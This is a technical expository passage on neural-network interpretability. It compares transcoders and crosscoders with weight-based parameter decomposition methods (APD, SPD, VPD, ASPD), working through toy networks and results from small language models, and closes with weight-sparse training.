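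Even when the error terms are small, the substitute may calculate the answer differently from the original model. A cross-layer transcoder can skip steps by writing directly to many later layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a chain of seven latents for Copenhagen, each activating the next. The cross-layer version collapsed this chain into latents at layer 1. This made the graph easier to read, but it also removed a loop in which latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other across layers. If the original model has this loop, the simpler graph is wrong about its mechanism.

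Ameisen and colleagues measured such differences by making the same changes to activations in the substitute and in the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The disagreement grew with each further layer, especially in the size of the effects. With larger dictionaries, the effects matched less well in size and seemed to match slightly less well in direction, even though these dictionaries reconstructed the MLP outputs better. The researchers suspect that the fixed scaling factors are partly responsible.

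Predictions about particular latents were more accurate. The influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first latent from the original model. This is high enough for the graphs to be useful in choosing experiments, but not high enough to treat an untested arrow as established.

### Are these methods progress?

Critics who distinguish features of the activations from features of the model consider transcoders and crosscoders an improvement on SAEs, because both use information from more than one place in the network. But they think the plain versions still have some of the same problems.

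Suppose an MLP rotates a plane, and all its inputs lie on a curve. A transcoder can divide the curve into short stretches and learn a latent for each, although the network applies the same rotation everywhere. A crosscoder trained on the activations before and after the MLP can do the same. If several layers represent coloured shapes, a latent for blue squares can be the sparsest choice in every layer, even when later neurons process colour and shape separately.

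The addition graph raises the same question in a real model. Its latents for particular digits and approximate sizes are readable and have the predicted effects, but other researchers have described addition in language models using periodic representations of numbers. Ameisen and colleagues say that their latents are not guaranteed to be the simplest way to divide the calculation, and that some of the roughly periodic ones may be artefacts. Similarly, the line-break study found that one rotation of a curve can replace many separate connections between latents.

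There is still a good case that these methods are progress. End-to-end training reduced the number of latents needed for the same predictions, and transcoders describe what a layer adds to the computation. In Ameisen and colleagues' tests, cross-layer transcoders did better than single-layer ones on every measure of interpretability and reconstruction, and both did much better than neurons with their weaker values removed. Most importantly, a graph describes intermediate steps that researchers can test, and possibly disprove, by intervening on the model.

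A more direct remedy would be to penalise connections as well as active latents during training. In the network where one later neuron responds to blue and another to square, a dictionary of coloured shapes needs four connections to these neurons, two for each, whereas separate latents for colour and shape need only two in total. But the dictionary of coloured shapes has fewer active latents, so which dictionary training would produce depends on how heavily each penalty is weighted.

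## Can decomposing the weights explain the directions?

SAEs and transcoders start from activations, and researchers must then work out how the network's weights act on the latents. Parameter decomposition starts from the weights and splits them into parts, only a few of which the network needs on any one input. Each part reads along certain directions and writes along others, so the analysis produces the directions. If the method works, we could explain a sparse direction by identifying the part of the weights that reads it.

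### Parts that add up to the network

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). They write all of a network's weights as one long vector $\theta^*$ and look for vectors $P_1, \dots, P_C$ of the same length that meet three conditions:

- Faithfulness: the parts add up to $\theta^*$.
- Minimality: on any input, a few parts are enough to reproduce the network's output.
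- Simplicity: each part involves as few layers, and as few directions within each layer, as possible.

Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in many neurons across several layers. Braun and colleagues argue that this knowledge is still a single vector in the space of weights. Removing that vector should change the output only when the network uses the fact.

APD uses gradients to estimate each part's effect on the output, adds up the $k$ parts with the largest estimated effects and runs the network with only those weights. Training then adjusts the parts so that this reduced network's output matches the original's. A penalty on their singular values keeps the parts simple. In some experiments the researchers also matched hidden activations, because a set of parts could otherwise produce the right output by a different computation.

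The method is hard to use beyond toy models. Each part has as many numbers as the whole network, and the user has to choose $k$ in advance. Gradients are also often poor estimates of the effect of removing a part. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduces a second method, SPD, designed to avoid these problems. SPD uses a stricter test of whether a part is needed.

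### When a part is unneeded

The parcel network makes a small example. The matrix that carries weight and length to the two neurons splits into two parts:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The left part passes on the weight and the right part passes on the length. The neurons have thresholds of 5 and 8, as before.

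| Product | Charge | Charge without the weight part | Charge without the length part | Parts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Umbrella (1, 9) | 1 | 1 | 0 | Length |
| Dumbbell (10, 2) | 5 | 0 | 5 | Weight |
| Guitar (6, 10) | 3 | 2 | 1 | Both |

A part of the weights is sparse if removing it makes no difference on most inputs. This differs from sparsity in an SAE, where a latent is inactive when its encoder outputs zero. On an umbrella, the weight part's value is 1, but the part counts as inactive because the weight neuron stays below its threshold whether the part is present, absent or half removed.

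Both parts have rank one, meaning each is the product of a writing vector and a reading vector, $uv^{\mathsf T}$. The weight part reads along (1, 0), so this direction comes from the network's weights and not from a fit to the activations. When a part is needed on an input, the value the weights read along its direction affects the output.

Decomposing the weights can help with the layer that computes $x^2$, where an SAE could miss the direction that the next layer uses. The output weights are a single row, (1, 2, 2), which has rank one. If the row is kept whole, it counts as one part, which is needed whenever $x$ is above zero. Splitting the row would not reduce the number of parts needed on any input, so there is no reason for the decomposition to depart from the direction that the next layer uses.

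### Stochastic parameter decomposition, step by step

SPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts:

$$W^l \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} u^l_c\,(v^l_c)^{\mathsf T}$$

There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. For a matrix of 768 by 3,072, a part takes 3,840 numbers instead of about 2.4 million. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. Run the original network on a batch of inputs and record its outputs and the activations that enter each matrix.
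2. For each part, take the dot product of its reading vector with the incoming activation. A tiny network turns this number into an estimate $g$ between 0 and 1, the part's causal importance on that input.
3. Draw a random number $r$ between 0 and 1 for each part, and multiply the part by $m = g + (1-g)\,r$.
4. Run the network with these altered weights and compare its output with the original.
5. Adjust the parts and the importance estimates to reduce the total loss.

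A part with an importance of 1 always stays whole. One with an importance of 0 may keep any fraction of its strength. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{faithful}} + \beta_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{output}} + \beta_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{layerwise}} + \beta_3 \sum_{l,c} |g^l_c|^p$$

The first term is the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the parts. The next two measure how much the output changes when the random removal affects all layers at once and when it affects one layer at a time. The last term pushes the importances towards zero, since SPD could otherwise score every part as essential.

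Removing unneeded parts at random is a stricter test than removing them all together. Suppose one part adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 3, so SPD must treat both as needed.

This strictness also rules out cheating with a lookup table, which would have a separate part for each training input, built to give the right output on that input alone, plus one more part that makes the total come out right. The lookup table would pass if we fully removed every part except the one for the current input. With random removal, the other parts stay partly switched on and spoil the answer.

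For the same reason, the parcel network can't have one part per product. If a single part handled guitars and we could remove it on umbrellas and dumbbells, it would have to read along a direction at right angles to the activations of both, and in a plane only the zero vector is at right angles to both.

### Toy models with known answers

Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on small networks whose mechanisms they believed they knew. The simplest was the toy model of superposition that stores five variables in two dimensions. SPD had 20 parts available and used five, one for each variable, leaving the other 15 close to zero. The recovered directions had an average cosine similarity of 1.000 with the true ones, and their lengths were right to within 1 per cent. On a version with 40 variables in ten dimensions, the directions were equally accurate and about 1 per cent too long. APD had made its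 parts about 10 per cent too short.

The researchers then inserted an identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, in the middle of the network. A transcoder could divide this step among more and more latents, each for a narrower range of inputs. SPD found five parts for the variables and two for the two-dimensional identity matrix, and those two were needed on almost every input. APD failed on this network.

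SPD's success is less certain on the network with 50 neurons that was supposed to compute 100 functions. SPD split the input weights into 100 parts, one per input, which closely matched how the original weights connected each input to the neurons. It split the output weights into 50 parts that were all needed together, so they form a single block, whereas APD had found 100 separate parts there. Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD is right, but they were unsure of the true answer beforehand. Bhagat and colleagues found that this network gets its advantage from accidental mixing, which makes the "known answer" even less certain. The 100 parts accurately describe the input weights, but they don't show that the network computes 100 separate functions.

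SPD also recovered parts for each input when the neurons were spread over two or three layers, though the results depended on the random seed. APD had struggled with more than two layers. In the one-layer network, SPD's result depended on the weight $\beta_3$ in the loss. If $\beta_3$ was too low, the same input needed several parts, and if it was too high, SPD split the output block into about 100 pieces and reproduced the outputs poorly.

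### A language model taken apart

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a successor called VPD to their own small language model. The model has four layers and 67 million weights, about 28 million of them outside the table of token vectors. They decomposed all 24 matrices in its attention modules and MLPs.

After training with random removal alone, an optimiser could still find combinations of supposedly unneeded parts whose removal made the model's output worse than random. VPD therefore also trains against an adversary that searches for the most damaging removal. It also adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than the share of inputs on which a part is needed. Without this penalty, one part sometimes served two unrelated purposes, one when the dot product with its reading vector was positive and another when it was negative.

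About 10,000 of the 38,912 available parts remained in use. An average of 205 of these, or 2.1 per cent, were needed at each token position. The table shows how well the parts reproduce the model. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Weights in use | Next-token loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
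| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded parts removed by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with an importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

An explanation that uses only the 205 needed parts therefore explains a noticeably worse model. The adversarial test is more worrying. With 20 steps of search, the adversary could move the predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83. With 160 steps it could move them by 25, and with 320 steps by 40. Some combinations of "unneeded" parts therefore matter a great deal, and Bushnaq and colleagues say the decomposition is less robust than they would like.

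One can describe the roles of many parts from their connections as well as from the texts. In layer 1, a part of the key weights responds to the word "it", and a part of the query weights responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs. Together they raise a verb's attention to a preceding "it". This description is more informative about the direction for "it" than a label is, because it identifies one of the computations involving the direction.

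Two other attention parts are needed on 96.7 and 99.8 per cent of tokens. They make tokens attend to the text just before them in several heads at once. When the researchers removed their contribution, attention to recent tokens collapsed in all the heads that had shown it. Minimality did not stop VPD from finding parts that are used almost constantly. An SAE's sparsity penalty would discourage a latent for a variable used this often, and a study of one head at a time would miss how the behaviour is spread across heads.

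The researchers also edited by hand a part needed for predicting emoticons, changing its writing vector so that the model would write "o" instead. The edit worked, but a conventional fine-tuning method had fewer side effects when trained on 947 examples. They chose this behaviour because the model seemed to have a few parts devoted to it, which makes it a favourable case for this kind of edit.

### Comparison with transcoders

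Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the same model and used each method to replace all four MLPs. For a given number of active units, VPD harmed the predictions less than either single-layer or cross-layer transcoders, under all three ways of counting the units. But VPD trains on the model's final output, whereas these transcoders trained on each layer's output. When all the methods trained on matching objectives, VPD no longer had a clear lead, though its performance depended less on being tested the way it was trained.

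The researchers also compared how coherent the units are. They gave a language model several texts on which a unit was active and one on which it was not, and asked it to pick out the odd one. When they ignored importances below 0.1, VPD's parts scored about as well as ordinary transcoder latents and better than latents trained on the final output.

VPD and transcoders differ most clearly in whether increasing their capacity causes more splitting. When the researchers increased VPD's capacity eightfold, the number of parts in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, excluding parts active less than once in a million tokens. With transcoders, the number of latents in use rose roughly in line with the size of the dictionary. Leask and colleagues had found that larger SAEs keep producing narrower latents, so a method whose number of parts levels off is an advance. The stable number shows that VPD's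 objective favors a particular level of detail, but we would still need independent evidence that the network's computation is organized at that level.

### Decomposing larger models

A weight matrix has many possible decompositions, and Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that the weights alone can't tell us which one matches the mechanisms that the model uses. They bring the activations back in. Their method, ASPD, learns a sparse dictionary of activations and a set of rank-one weight parts together. Each latent switches one weight part on or off. If $x_t$ is the activation entering a matrix at token $t$, the method approximates the matrix's output as

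$$\hat y_t = \sum_c g_{t,c}\,(v_c \cdot x_t)\,u_c$$

where $g_{t,c}$ is 1 if latent $c$ is active and 0 otherwise. Training compares $\hat y_t$ with the true output of that matrix, so it doesn't have to send a signal back from the end of the network. This makes larger models feasible.

Cao and colleagues decomposed one matrix in each of three models into parts, about 32 of which are active per token. The table gives scores on a test like the one above, in which a language model picks out an intruder from five examples and guessing would score 0.20.

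| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder, treated as a weight decomposition | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

They also trained a separate SAE on each matrix's output and found the latent that each part affected most. A language model rated ASPD's parts and these latents as more similar in meaning than random pairs in all three models. For VPD's parts, this held clearly only in GPT-2 and Qwen, and the similarity was weaker. In Qwen, the researchers then removed the parts with the strongest effect on a chosen SAE latent. Compared with removing random parts, the resulting change was 6.7 times as concentrated on that latent for ASPD, 2.5 times for the transcoder and 0.9 times for VPD.

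VPD's poor results raise serious doubts about whether it will scale. But the developers of a rival method ran these tests, and they applied VPD to single matrices instead of whole networks. VPD also has many settings to get right. The tests favour parts that line up with sparse activation latents, and ASPD trains for that alignment.

More importantly, ASPD gives up much of what made parameter decomposition attractive. Cao and colleagues dropped the requirements that the parts add up to the original weights and that inactive parts be removable in any combination, because these had mixed or negative effects in their tests. A part is again inactive because its fitted code is zero. They also show that a transcoder is a special case of their formula, so ASPD may share the transcoder's tendency to learn combinations such as blue squares.

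Decomposing the weights can still show how they pass information on. The researchers decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 parts and returned to the sentences about Mary and John. They found a query part and a key part that contribute strongly to the attention pattern of one of the layer 8 heads that signal which name is repeated. Removing this pair from the weights largely suppressed the pattern. The head receives information from parts in layers 3 and 5 that respond to repeated names and repeated sequences.

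By late 2026, researchers had scaled the stricter test to a model with 67 million weights and the looser one to a single matrix of a model with 8 billion.

### More than one answer

The parcel network shows how the choice of parts can depend on the data even under the strict test. Its matrix also splits like this:

$$W = \frac{1}{44}\begin{pmatrix}54&-6\\90&-10\end{pmatrix} + \frac{1}{44}\begin{pmatrix}-10&6\\-90&54\end{pmatrix}$$

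Both parts have rank one. The left part turns a guitar's activation into (6, 10) and an umbrella's into zero. The right part turns an umbrella's activation into (1, 9) and a guitar's into zero. Computing the output therefore requires one part for a guitar or an umbrella, both for a dumbbell and neither for a mug.

If the four products are equally common, the new split needs an average of one part per parcel, the same as weight and length. If half of the parcels are guitars and the other three products are equally common, the new split still needs 1 part on average, while weight and length need 1.33. The split with a guitar part would then be more minimal, although the neurons still respond to weight and length.

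This failure is milder than the product dictionary's. The parts still add up to the real weights, so together they give the right charge for skis, which the dictionary could not. But that the weights "read" a part's input direction is weaker evidence than it first appears, because a matrix reads every direction that it doesn't map to zero, and the training data help to decide which of these become parts.

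Bushnaq and colleagues accept a version of this problem. We want a short description of the computation, and a short list of the weights used on each input is only a proxy for it. They have no general measure of how simple a part is. Their maps of how parts influence one another also don't explain how several parts interact at a neuron's nonlinearity, where much of the computation takes place.

In superposition, inactive circuits still add noise to the output, so whether a circuit is unneeded is a matter of degree. The noise mostly cancels, but an unrestricted adversary could remove every circuit whose noise is negative and keep the rest, which would ruin the output even if the decomposition were good. VPD therefore makes its adversary use the same removal across a batch of inputs, so that it can't exploit the noise on any single input. The researchers suggest requiring enough robustness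 to cover the removals that people would realistically make, but they don't know how much that is.

Each rank-one part belongs to one matrix, but a mechanism may span several layers, so recovering it can require grouping parts. In the toy models, the researchers could group the parts by hand because they knew the answer. For the language model, they developed a clustering method, but it groups only parts that are needed at the same token position, so it would miss a mechanism whose query and key parts work at different positions. They mostly didn't use clustering because single parts were already interpretable, but interpreting single parts doesn't recover the whole mechanism.

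The size of the network that VPD uses to estimate the importance of every part remains an obstacle. Going by its published dimensions, its eight layers alone have about 400 million weights, some 14 times as many as the matrices it helps to decompose. Bushnaq and colleagues had argued in the SPD paper that a complicated estimator is less of a concern here than a complicated encoder would be in an SAE. A powerful encoder might find a feature that the network itself could never read, whereas an importance estimate has to hold up when parts are actually removed from the network's weights. This is a good reply for the removals that are tested, but an estimate can pass those tests and still fail on other removals, as the adversary's success after 160 steps shows.

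### Training networks with sparse weights

Another approach is to train a network that is easier to decompose. Barez and colleagues list weight-sparse training among the methods for making networks interpretable by design, and *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao and others, 2025) applies this kind of training to language models. If training forces most weights to be exactly zero, each neuron has only a few connections, so a graph of the network has few arrows from the start. In the parcel network, such training would favour separate axes for weight and length, because mixing them would require extra connections.

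Requiring most weights to be zero can't improve the best achievable training loss and will usually make it worse, because ordinary training at the same size allows all of these networks and others too. A larger sparse network can make up for some of this, but it requires more computation.

A readable circuit in a sparse network is good evidence that a network can do the task that way, but an ordinary network may do it differently. Ordinary training doesn't favor that circuit in the same way, and small changes in training can change what a network learns. For example, replacing the square of the error with its fourth power changed how a small network handled 100 inputs. To apply the explanation to an ordinary network, researchers would have to match variables in the two networks and test the match with interchange interventions.
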